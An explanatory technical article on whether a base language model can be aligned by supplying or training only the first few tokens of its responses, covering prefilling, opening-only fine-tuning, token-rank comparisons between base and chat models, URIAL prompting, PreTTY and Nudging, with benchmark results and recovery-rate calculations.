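# Fine-Tuning Only the Initial Response Tokens to Align Language Models

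## What it means to change only the opening of a response

Fine-tuning only the initial response tokens means training a language model on just the first few tokens of each answer and letting it continue from there as it otherwise would. Researchers have studied this method, along with others that require no training, as a substitute for some of the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. How well these methods can work depends on how much of ordinary tuning's effect comes from changing the first few tokens.

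### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A token is a unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark, or a line break. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Each token becomes input for all the tokens after it, and the process never revises earlier tokens.

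Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. A base model may answer a question, but it may also repeat the question or write several more, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

Developers then tune the base model, often in three stages; the recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) runs them in this order:

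- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and example responses, so that the model learns to reproduce the responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on two responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($r^+$) and one rejected ($r^-$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave its loss as $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid x)}\big)$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $p_\theta$ the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.
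- Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards lets the model sample its own responses. An automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of unit tests, scores each one, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable.

Training pipelines vary. Olmo 3, an open model family used in several of the key experiments, branches after a shared round of SFT on reasoning traces. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the instruction-following variant then gets a second round of SFT, followed by DPO and RL, while the reasoning variant goes straight to DPO and RL. Some researchers skip SFT and DPO and apply RL directly to the base model. Here, full fine-tuning means training on every token of the response, whether the update changes all the weights or only a small added set.

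### Splitting a response in two

Call the first $k$ tokens of a response the opening, $c$, and everything after them the continuation, $y$. Because the tokens come in order, the probability of the whole response factors exactly:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to separate two possible effects of RL on a model: making good openings more likely, or improving what follows a given opening. The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any model and any $k$, so we have to measure which factor a given round of tuning changes.

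An invented example shows how much the first factor can do alone. Suppose a model starts its answers to maths problems in only two ways. After "Let me work through this" it reaches the right answer 80% of the time, and after "The answer is" 30% of the time. The base model picks the first opening with probability 0.1, so its overall accuracy is

$$0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.35.$$

Now let tuning raise that probability to 0.9 and do nothing else:

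$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.75.$$

Accuracy has more than doubled, from 35% to 75%, but the tuned model continues each opening exactly as it did before, so its accuracy given either opening is unchanged. A benchmark that scores only final answers can't distinguish this model from one that got better at the steps after the opening. In this example, changing how often the model uses each opening can raise accuracy to at most 80%, and any further gain has to come from the second factor.

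The 80% has to be the accuracy when the opening is imposed on every problem. If we instead average over the responses where the model sampled the opening itself, the figure can differ, because the model may produce "Let me work through this" more often on easy problems. For a single prompt, accuracy after an opening is the same whether the model sampled the opening or someone imposed it.

To locate the change that tuning made, researchers compare the next-token distributions of the tuned and the base model position by position. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

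$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $p$ puts weight on tokens to which $q$ gives little. In the invented example, with each opening treated as one token, the divergence of the tuned model from the base is $0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$ at the opening and zero at every later position. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number, so Wang and colleagues computed both directions.

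Both models must receive the same preceding text. Otherwise, one early difference could lead them to write different text from then on, and every later position would look changed too. Wang and colleagues therefore ran both models over identical responses, first those written by the RL-trained model and then those written by the base model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison over harmful answers from a third model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment shallow when it changes the distribution mainly over the first few tokens.

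Even if divergence is largest at the opening, the later divergence may not be negligible. The divergence over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, and a reasoning answer can run to thousands of tokens. A divergence of only 0.001 at each of 5,000 later positions adds up to 5, compared with 1.76 at the opening.

### Three ways to intervene

**Prefilling** supplies the opening as fixed text and lets the model write the continuation. It sets $p(c \mid x)$ to 1 for one chosen $c$ and does not change $p(y \mid x, c)$, because the weights stay the same. In the invented example, prefilling the better opening gives 80%. However, someone has to find that opening, and the same text must work for every prompt.

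**Letting another model write the opening** removes that restriction. Model A samples the opening and model B continues it, so the response comes from $p_A(c \mid x)\, p_B(y \mid x, c)$, and the opening can vary with the prompt. Wang and colleagues did this with a base model and its RL-trained counterpart, switching models two tokens after the first blank line. The length of the opening matters a great deal because two tokens can hardly contain any of the solution, while 200 tokens may contain most of it, in which case model B's good score is partly due to model A.

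**Opening-only tuning** changes the weights, but computes the training loss on the first $k$ response tokens only. Write the whole response as $r = (c, y)$, with tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and length $|r|$. SFT on full responses minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)} \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}),$$

and the truncated version stops the sum early:

$$L_k(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)} \sum_{t=1}^{\min(k,\,|r|)} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}).$$

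The full loss is the sum of $-\log p_\theta(c \mid x)$ and $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, and the truncated loss keeps only the first term. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained this way with $k$ as low as 8. The same truncation works for the other kinds of tuning. In DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are also sums over tokens, and both sums can stop at $k$. In RL, the reward can still be based on the complete response while the policy update uses only its first tokens, as in *BPPO* (2026).

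Even when the loss covers only the opening tokens, training can change the continuation, because the same weights produce both. A training step that makes "Let me work through this" more likely can also make what follows it better or worse. In the invented example, the 80% and the 30% might both change.

Ji and colleagues trained mostly on openings, but they mixed in some full-length responses out of concern that openings alone would make the model forget the structure of a complete solution. In their tests, accuracy peaked when full-length responses made up 10% of the examples, and they used 30% for their smallest data set.

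Wang and colleagues found the same coupling with a much smaller intervention. They edited one weight matrix in a model's last layer until a chosen two-token opening reached an average probability of 0.95 on a handful of maths prompts. The edit alone made the model noticeably worse at predicting web text. Adding a correction term that limited the edit's effect on ordinary text kept those predictions almost as good as before.

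A good score after opening-only tuning does not by itself show that the opening caused the gain. A cleaner test is to prefill the same opening in the tuned and base models and compare their continuations. If the continuations are equally accurate, the opening accounts for the gain.

**Prefix-tuning** is different from these three methods, despite the similar name. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) placed a short sequence of trainable vectors in front of the input, at every layer of the network, and froze all the model's weights. The vectors do not correspond to real words. They had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, and on tasks such as turning a data table into a sentence, training them worked about as well as training the whole model. The loss covered every token of the output. Prefix-tuning reduces the number of parameters trained, whereas opening-only tuning reduces the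 number of response tokens used for training and may update every weight in the model. The literature does not always distinguish the two. For example, *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) discusses both Li and Liang's vectors and the eight-token training of Ji and colleagues under the heading "Prefix Tuning".

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the reason to expect a few tokens to be enough comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

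Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, using SFT without preference training or RL. They took 750 of the examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the responses uniform. Crowd workers then compared answers from the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RL on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

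These results date from the spring of 2023, and newer models have since replaced the products LIMA was compared with. The percentages also count ties in LIMA's favour. LIMA did worse where it had few training examples. It was trained on only 13 safety-related examples and responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

LIMA's experiment supports the superficial alignment hypothesis less strongly than its small number of examples might suggest. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but a thousand good examples could also teach a model something beyond format. The training set still held about 750,000 tokens, roughly 750 per example, and the loss was the standard one over whole responses. The further claim that the *opening* accounts for most of the effect needs evidence about where in a response tuning acts, which Lin and colleagues began to provide by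 comparing base and chat models token by token. Researchers have since proposed formal versions of the hypothesis, including the one by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

### Measuring how much comes back

Comparing a light method with full fine-tuning calls for a common scale. The recovery rate is the share of the full method's gain that the light method reaches:

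$$R = \frac{s_{\text{light}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

where each $s$ is a score on the same benchmark. A rate of 0 means no improvement over the base model, and 1 means parity with the fully tuned one. Rates above 1 are possible. In the invented example, prefilling scores 80% against the tuned model's 75%, so $R = 45/40$, or about 113%.

Real cases are similar. Wang and colleagues measured pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response is correct, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model Olmo-3-7B scored 42.2% on its own and 77.9% when its response was prefilled with two tokens (a period with a blank line, then "Okay"). Its RL-trained counterpart scored 75.0% without prefilling. Prefilling therefore gained 35.7 points over the base model and RL training gained 32.8, which gives a recovery rate of 35.7/32.8, or 109%.

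The gains from prefilling and RL can't be added together, because the two interventions overlap. Prefilling alone adds 35.7 points and RL alone adds 32.8. Adding both gains to the baseline would give 110.7%, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues measured the combination at 75.3%, practically the same as RL alone. RL had already made this opening much more likely, so supplying it added almost nothing. For the same reason, if one light method recovers 60% of a gain and another recovers 50%, those figures don't show how much the two recover together.

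The recovery rate is also only as stable as its denominator, the RL-trained model's gain over the base model. Under a different prompt, which asked for the final answer in a box, the same base model scored 35.2% without prefilling and 73.6% with it. The RL-trained model, which had been trained with another prompt, scored only 52.8%, so the recovery rate was 218%. Prefilling had gained only a few points more than before, and most of the jump in the rate came from the RL-trained model's low score.

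## Where a chat model's word choices differ from its base model's

Lin and colleagues checked how highly a base model ranked each token in its chat counterpart's answers, to find where tuning affects a response.

### Ranking each token under the base model

They let a chat model answer 1,000 prompts greedily, which means always taking the most probable next token. At each position $t$ they gave the base model the same question and the chat model's answer up to that point, $o_{<t}$. They then sorted the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and noted where the chat model's token $o_t$ stood in the list. This base rank is

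$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, o_{<t}) > p_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})\}.$$

It sorts positions into three groups:

- **Unshifted** ($\eta_t = 1$): the base model, decoding greedily, would have produced the same token.
- **Marginal** ($\eta_t = 2$ or $3$): the base model would often produce the token when sampling.
- **Shifted** ($\eta_t > 3$): the base model would rarely produce the token.

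On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues report a shifted share of 5–7%, though they give 5–8% in their conclusion. They compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. The shares were similar across the pairs, even though Llama-2-Chat was trained with both SFT and RL on human feedback and the other two chat models with SFT only.

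Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. Some open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great", "glad"), and others start a list ("Here", "including", "1"). Words such as "However", "Instead", "sorry" and "cannot" often introduce a warning or a refusal, and "Remember" introduces a closing reminder. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the tokens for the name "Chihuahua" and for the dog's weight and length were also the base model's top choices.

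The differences were also largest at the start of a response. KL divergence between the two models fell as the response went on, and soon after the fifth position, the chat model's token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions. Near the end of a response, the base model could give the chat model's token a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mainly supplies an assistant's style. They noted that Llama-2's base model answered fluently once its response began "Thank you for asking! The".

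### How much a few changed tokens can do

In this comparison, the base model always continues the chat model's text, so the 77.7% measures agreement at each token, not the similarity of two complete answers. If the other 22.3% of positions were scattered at random, a base model decoding greedily on its own would depart from the chat model's answer after about $1/0.223 \approx 4.5$ tokens. Because the differences cluster early, it would usually depart sooner. After that it would be continuing a different text, and the 77.7% would no longer apply. A small share of changed tokens could therefore mean either a small effect or a very large one.

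Many of the tokens on which the two models agree are also easy to predict. The Llama tokenizer splits "Superman cartoon" into "Super", "man", "cart" and "oon", and any competent model can predict "oon" after "Superman cart". Each such token counts as much as one that determines whether the model answers or refuses.

A token's probability can change considerably with little or no change in its rank. In an answer about Superman's creators, after the words "two American comic book", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and ranked "artists" third at 13%. The position counts as marginal, although the probability of "artists" more than tripled. The change can be even larger at an unshifted position, where the same token could rank first in both models with a probability of 20% in one and 95% in the other.

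Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token,

$$B = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over responses of length $N$. It can be read as the effective number of plausible next tokens. Tuning reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by up to ten at the beginning of the response, for example from 12 to 1.2. This matters whenever software samples from the model. On science and maths questions from the MMLU benchmark, the base model Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% under cautious sampling and 63.5% under unrestricted sampling. Its tuned counterpart went only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A test based on greedy decoding misses most of that benefit.

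The same work offers a partial explanation for why divergence falls over the course of a response. The branching factor usually declined with length in base models too, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. Both models have fewer options as the text gets longer, so some of their later agreement probably has little to do with which part of the response tuning affects.

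The two models also received different prompts. Lin and colleagues used the chat model's official format, which for Llama-2-Chat included a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) asking for helpful, respectful and safe answers. The base model got only the question in a plain template. Some of the early polite and cautionary words may therefore come from the system prompt rather than from fine-tuning.

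A low share of shifted tokens does not show that training changed only style. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the rank test after further pretraining intended to add specialist knowledge, and found that 2.18% of tokens had shifted in one domain and 1.24% in mathematics. The share also depends on the training method. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), SFT shifted far more tokens than RL did on reasoning tasks. The basic pattern holds in larger models. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the test on model pairs that included Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that disagreement rose where the base model was uncertain.

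Learning what the changed tokens do requires inserting them into text that the base model is writing. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, did this with the small model Qwen3-0.6B-Base on six maths benchmarks. At each step they compared its next-token distribution with that of Qwen3-8B, a larger reasoning model. Wherever the two distributions diverged sharply, the larger model supplied one token and the base model then continued.

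Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised average accuracy from 13.0% to 29.1%, and replacing about 13% raised it to 52.4%. The version of the small model tuned for reasoning scored 43.4%. Replacing a small share of tokens can thus have as large an effect as tuning, though the comparison is somewhat biased in favor of replacement. The replacement tokens come from the larger model, which has about 13 times as many parameters and scored 78.1% by itself, so they may add ability that tuning the small model would not have produced. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reduces that problem by swapping tokens between a base model and its own RL-trained version.

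The results give less support to intervening on the opening alone. The strongest disagreements were most common around 5% of the way through a response and had thinned out by 20%. Yet when Shen and colleagues replaced 25% of the tokens, all at the start of the response, accuracy reached 25.7%, nearly double the base score but below the result from 4% targeted replacement. Those early replacements covered most of the early disagreements, so corrections later in the response probably mattered too. These are reasoning tasks, on which *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also found the effect of tuning less superficial than earlier work on chat models had suggested.

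### URIAL: three examples in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues reasoned from their token counts that if tuning mostly teaches style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might replace tuning. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), places a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before the user's question and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

The text starts with a system prompt adapted from Llama-2-Chat's, followed by three questions with example answers. The questions are how best to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The answers use many of the tokens identified as shifted. They begin with a greeting, give the main content in a numbered list where that fits, and end with a summary or an offer of more help. The answer about the friend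 declines the request, acknowledges the user's anger and suggests lawful alternatives.

Unlike prefilling, URIAL lets the model generate its own opening, and its examples influence every token of the response. Its success would support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it can't show that the opening is the part that matters.

Lin and colleagues tested the models on 800 ordinary prompts and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated answers to the ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated answers to the harmful ones for safety. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a plain template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 4.47. URIAL therefore recovered 91% of the chat model's gain over the plain template. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, it recovered 105%, with scores of 3.33 for the template,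 4.74 for URIAL and 4.67 for the chat model. Mistral-7b also scored higher with URIAL than Mistral's own tuned version did, 4.63 to 4.44.

The safety rating changed the most. For Llama-2-7b, it rose from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight examples, compared with 5.00 for the chat model. The longer prompt slightly lowered the other ratings.

Human annotators compared the answers to 100 of the prompts. They judged 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70b pairs to be ties, and favoured URIAL about two to one in the rest. However, URIAL's examples demonstrate a style that raises scores for engagement and clarity. Its inventors also expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents would still need tuning.

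### Harder tests of the prompt

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows their averages beside the original scores.

| Base model | Lin and colleagues (1–5): URIAL | Tuned | Zhao and colleagues (1–10): URIAL | Tuned |
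|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | – | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL scored close to the tuned versions of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the models on which it had originally outperformed tuning. With newer and stronger models, it scored more than two points below the tuned versions. Those versions were tuned with better recipes, so the wider gap doesn't mean that their base models responded worse to prompting.

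Follow-up questions account for much of the gap between URIAL and tuned models. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on first questions and 5.09 on follow-ups, while its tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned model.

The gap remained on first questions alone, though the base models did fairly well without examples. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, the settings in URIAL's own code, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 without examples and 6.99 with URIAL. The tuned model scored 8.06, for a recovery rate of 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 6.25, 6.95 and 8.27, for a recovery rate of 35%. More random sampling lowered the base models' scores but hardly changed the tuned model's, which is consistent with the narrowing that Yang and colleagues measured.

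Zhao and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt separately. The system prompt made no clear difference. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 when shown the three answers without their questions, which is nearly the full effect, whereas showing the questions without answers lowered the score to 5.90. This fits the view that the examples work by demonstrating a style. But pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, well below the score with no examples, so the model is also affected by whether the answers address the questions.

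Adding more examples raised first-turn scores, but the scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Adding the three best examples found in a search to URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score to 7.81, which recovers 77% of the gain from tuning. However, Zhao and colleagues had selected those examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

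The same study also compared prompting and SFT on identical data, which removes the advantage that commercial tuned models get from larger data sets and preference training. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, beyond which SFT kept improving up to the full set of 4,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting with 20 to 30 examples did about as well as SFT on 2,000 or more. SFT was clearly better for both models on follow-up questions, even though its training data, like the prompt examples, had no follow-ups. The behavior learned through SFT carried over to a new kind of conversation, while the prompted models seemed tied to the single exchanges in their examples.

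Other tests gave mixed results. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested a model family adapted to Basque. The base model averaged 2.98, compared with 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after instruction tuning, so URIAL recovered 64% of the gain from tuning. The two methods scored almost the same on language quality and safety, and differed most on depth. *RIDE* (2025), which chooses and restyles the examples more systematically, put base Mistral-7B-v0.1 ahead of its tuned version on three data sets. URIAL had already beaten that tuned model in the original evaluation, so this result adds little about stronger tuned models.

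### Recovering a chat model's answers by prompting

Two models can get the same benchmark scores even when their answers differ. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, therefore tried to prompt a base model to write what its chat counterpart would have written. They reasoned that if a prompt can reliably bring out an ability, the base model already has it.

The researchers worked with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and two sets of open-ended questions: 434 on disputed topics and 50 requests for advice or information from the LIMA data. To compare two answers, they reduced each to its set of word stems and divided the number of stems the answers shared by the number of distinct stems across both. Two Llama 2 Chat answers to the same question overlap by only 0.34 on the advice questions and 0.36 on the disputed ones, so they used those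 figures as targets. For each prompt, they sampled five answers from the base model and kept the one closest to a chat answer.

The best prompt reached an overlap of 0.33 on the advice questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones, close to both targets. But that prompt included a GPT-4 summary of the chat model's answer to the question. The summary gave the base model the points to make, and choosing those points may be part of what the chat model learned in tuning. Without the summary, the best overlap on the disputed questions was 0.27, and URIAL's original examples gave 0.24. Keeping only the closest of five samples also raises the base model's scores. With the summary, the average overlap across all five was 0.25.

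Prompting without that hint closed most of the gap in quality ratings. On the disputed questions, GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the plain base model at 2.21 and of Llama 2 Chat at 4.78. URIAL's examples raised the base model's rating to 4.00. Using chat-model answers to the most similar other questions as examples raised it to 4.41, which closed 86% of the gap. With those examples, the depth rating rose from 1.49 to 4.00, compared with 4.48 for the chat model.

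Lake and colleagues also examined how tuning changed the content of the answers. The base model usually answered a disputed question with a plain yes or no, and its position varied from sample to sample. The chat model mostly presented both sides in one longer answer. Material that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. The researchers concluded that tuning selects and combines useful material the base model could already produce. Even so, a user who asks once gets different information from the two models, and "style" doesn't describe that change well. The study also covered only English questions with many acceptable answers, and the researchers deliberately left out most coding, rewriting and summarising tasks.

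## Making a base model follow instructions with a few supplied or adjusted tokens

Researchers have also tried much smaller interventions on base models than URIAL's long prompt. They have supplied the first one or two tokens of the answer, inserted an occasional word from a small chat model, and adjusted the probabilities of a few fixed tokens. Each method produced large gains, but only the first tests whether the opening of an answer is enough to make a base model follow instructions.

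### Two tokens of a translation

In *Prefix Text as a Yarn*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that a base model often fails even to start. When asked to translate a sentence, Llama-2-7B tended to continue in English. They tried ten phrasings of the request on 500 sentences in four translation directions, and on average only 31.8% of the attempts produced a translation of any quality.

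Their method, PreTTY, is prefilling with an opening that differs from prompt to prompt. They compared three ways of getting that opening:

- Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses, wrote the first two tokens.
- A small model built for the task wrote the first two tokens. For translation this was a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200.
- A bilingual dictionary supplied one token, the translation of the first word in the sentence that had an entry.

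The table gives the results on the Flores-101 test set in spBLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

| Llama-2-7B with | English to Chinese | English to Ukrainian | Chinese to English | Ukrainian to English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 7.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Better prompt | 5.9 | 11.0 | 24.3 | 34.2 | 18.9 |
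| One dictionary token | 12.0 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 27.2 | 18.6 |
| Two tokens from the SFT model | 13.3 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 33.6 | 23.4 |
| Two tokens from NLLB-200 | 14.2 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 34.6 | 24.2 |
| SFT on Alpaca | 13.6 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 34.4 | 23.9 |

Two tokens from the SFT model recovered 97% of its gain over the plain instruction, and two tokens from NLLB-200 recovered 102%. Llama-2 may have been trained on Flores-101, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on translations published after Llama-2's release. On those translations, the SFT model's tokens recovered 90% of the gain.

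The plain instruction is a weak baseline, however. The better prompt labels the source text with its language and ends with a label for the translation. With that prompt alone, the base model matched the SFT model when translating into English. The gain from the supplied tokens came when translating out of English, so much of their effect was probably to set the output language.

Starting the translation in the right language was not enough by itself. When Zhan and colleagues began the Chinese translations with random Chinese tokens, the score fell from 7.7 to 6.2, while with a random modal verb it was 8.0. The token has to fit the sentence, but the dictionary results show that it need not be the best possible start.

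Scores generally rose as Zhan and colleagues supplied more tokens from the small task model, but more slowly after the second. They suggest this is because the first token is sometimes a punctuation mark or a number. One of their example sentences opens with a quotation mark, and a translation that starts with the same mark could still continue in English until the second token rules that out. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The further rise beyond two tokens is harder to attribute to the base model.

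They also compared the base and SFT models directly. When both were given the SFT model's first token, the SFT model's second token was among the base model's top 20 candidates 90.8% of the time. The top 20 is a loose criterion, and this test covers only one token of the response. The scores for complete translations are better evidence that the base model could continue on its own.

Part-of-speech tagging helps to show what the opening contributes. The model labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and PreTTY supplies the first label. In French, the SFT model's first label was correct 18% of the time, yet supplying it raised the base model's precision from 45.0% to 54.8%. A label from a dedicated tagger, correct 89% of the time, raised it to 59.3%. Even a wrong label shows the model the form of the answer, which seems to account for much of the gain.

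The other task was summarising an article in a different language, with one worked example in the prompt. The base models already did about as well as their tuned counterparts or better, and the tuned model's opening tokens made their summaries worse. Mistral-7B's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell from 11.2 to 8.0. Opening tokens from a dedicated summarisation model instead raised it to 13.8.

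PreTTY is therefore good evidence that a very short opening can replace tuning, but the setting was favourable. The source sentence determines nearly everything a translation should contain, so a model that has started correctly has few major choices left. All the base models had 7 billion parameters. The best openings came from a model already tuned for the task, which could have written the rest of the answer too.

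### Words from a small chat model

*Nudging* uses a small chat model to help a large base model throughout the response. Base and chat models disagree more where the base model is uncertain, so Fei and colleagues used that uncertainty to decide where help is needed. The base model's highest token probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included more than 80% of the shifted positions.

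With a threshold $\gamma$, generation works as follows:

1. The base model writes greedily as long as its top token has a probability of at least $\gamma$.
2. When the top probability drops below $\gamma$, the small chat model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and drafts up to 16 tokens.
3. If the draft reaches the end of the response, the software adds all of it and stops. Otherwise it adds only the first word, and the base model resumes.

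Using whole words keeps Llama-2 from turning a supplied token into a different word. When the chat model supplied only the token "Sure", Llama-2 tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, without giving the models worked examples. They paired a 70-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter chat model for Llama-2, 27 billion with 2 billion for Gemma-2, and 7 billion with 1 billion for OLMo. They used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4, which had given the best results. The table shows average scores.

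| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | Both, with Nudging | Large chat model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 105% |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 93% |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 116% |

The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens in most cases, and about 5% for Gemma-2. Combining the models could also produce much higher scores than either achieved alone. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, the Gemma-2 base model scored 6.7% and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%.

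These recovery rates are high largely because the base scores are low. Gemma-2-27b solved only 6.7% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when given just an instruction. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei et al., 2025) measured 82.6% for the same base model with four worked examples in the prompt. Nudging reached 74.6% and the large chat model 85.4%. On this benchmark, then, the inserted words mostly brought out an ability that worked examples bring out at least as well.

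The small chat model is already a competent assistant. Nudging closes 78% of the gap to the large Gemma-2 chat model when the gap is measured from the small chat model instead of the base model. The large base model clearly adds something, and enlarging it raised scores much more than enlarging the chat model did.

As with the share of shifted tokens, a figure of 5% or 10% understates how much the small model decides. With a threshold of 0.4, the small model steps in where the base model gives every token a probability below 0.4, so any token chosen there carries more than $-\log_2 0.4 \approx 1.3$ bits of information for the base model. A token to which the base model gives 95% probability carries less than 0.1 bits. The small model also decides when the response ends.

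Much of what Nudging inserts is formatting or a transition. In one maths answer, it supplies "Sure, I'd" at the start and later "So, let's", which leads the base model into a step-by-step solution. The base model often needs help with the opening and with later points where the answer moves to a new step. Because Nudging intervenes at all of them, we can't tell from its scores how much the first few words would have achieved alone.

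The method did worse with Llama-3, whose developers had trained the small chat model extensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On GSM8K, the small chat model scored 73.3% alone and 68.5% when it nudged the 70-billion-parameter base model. Tuning had given the small model skills that the base model did not show in this test, and returning control to the base model after every word lost some of those skills. Recent chat models typically get this kind of training, so the Llama-3 result may apply to them better than the Llama-2 result.

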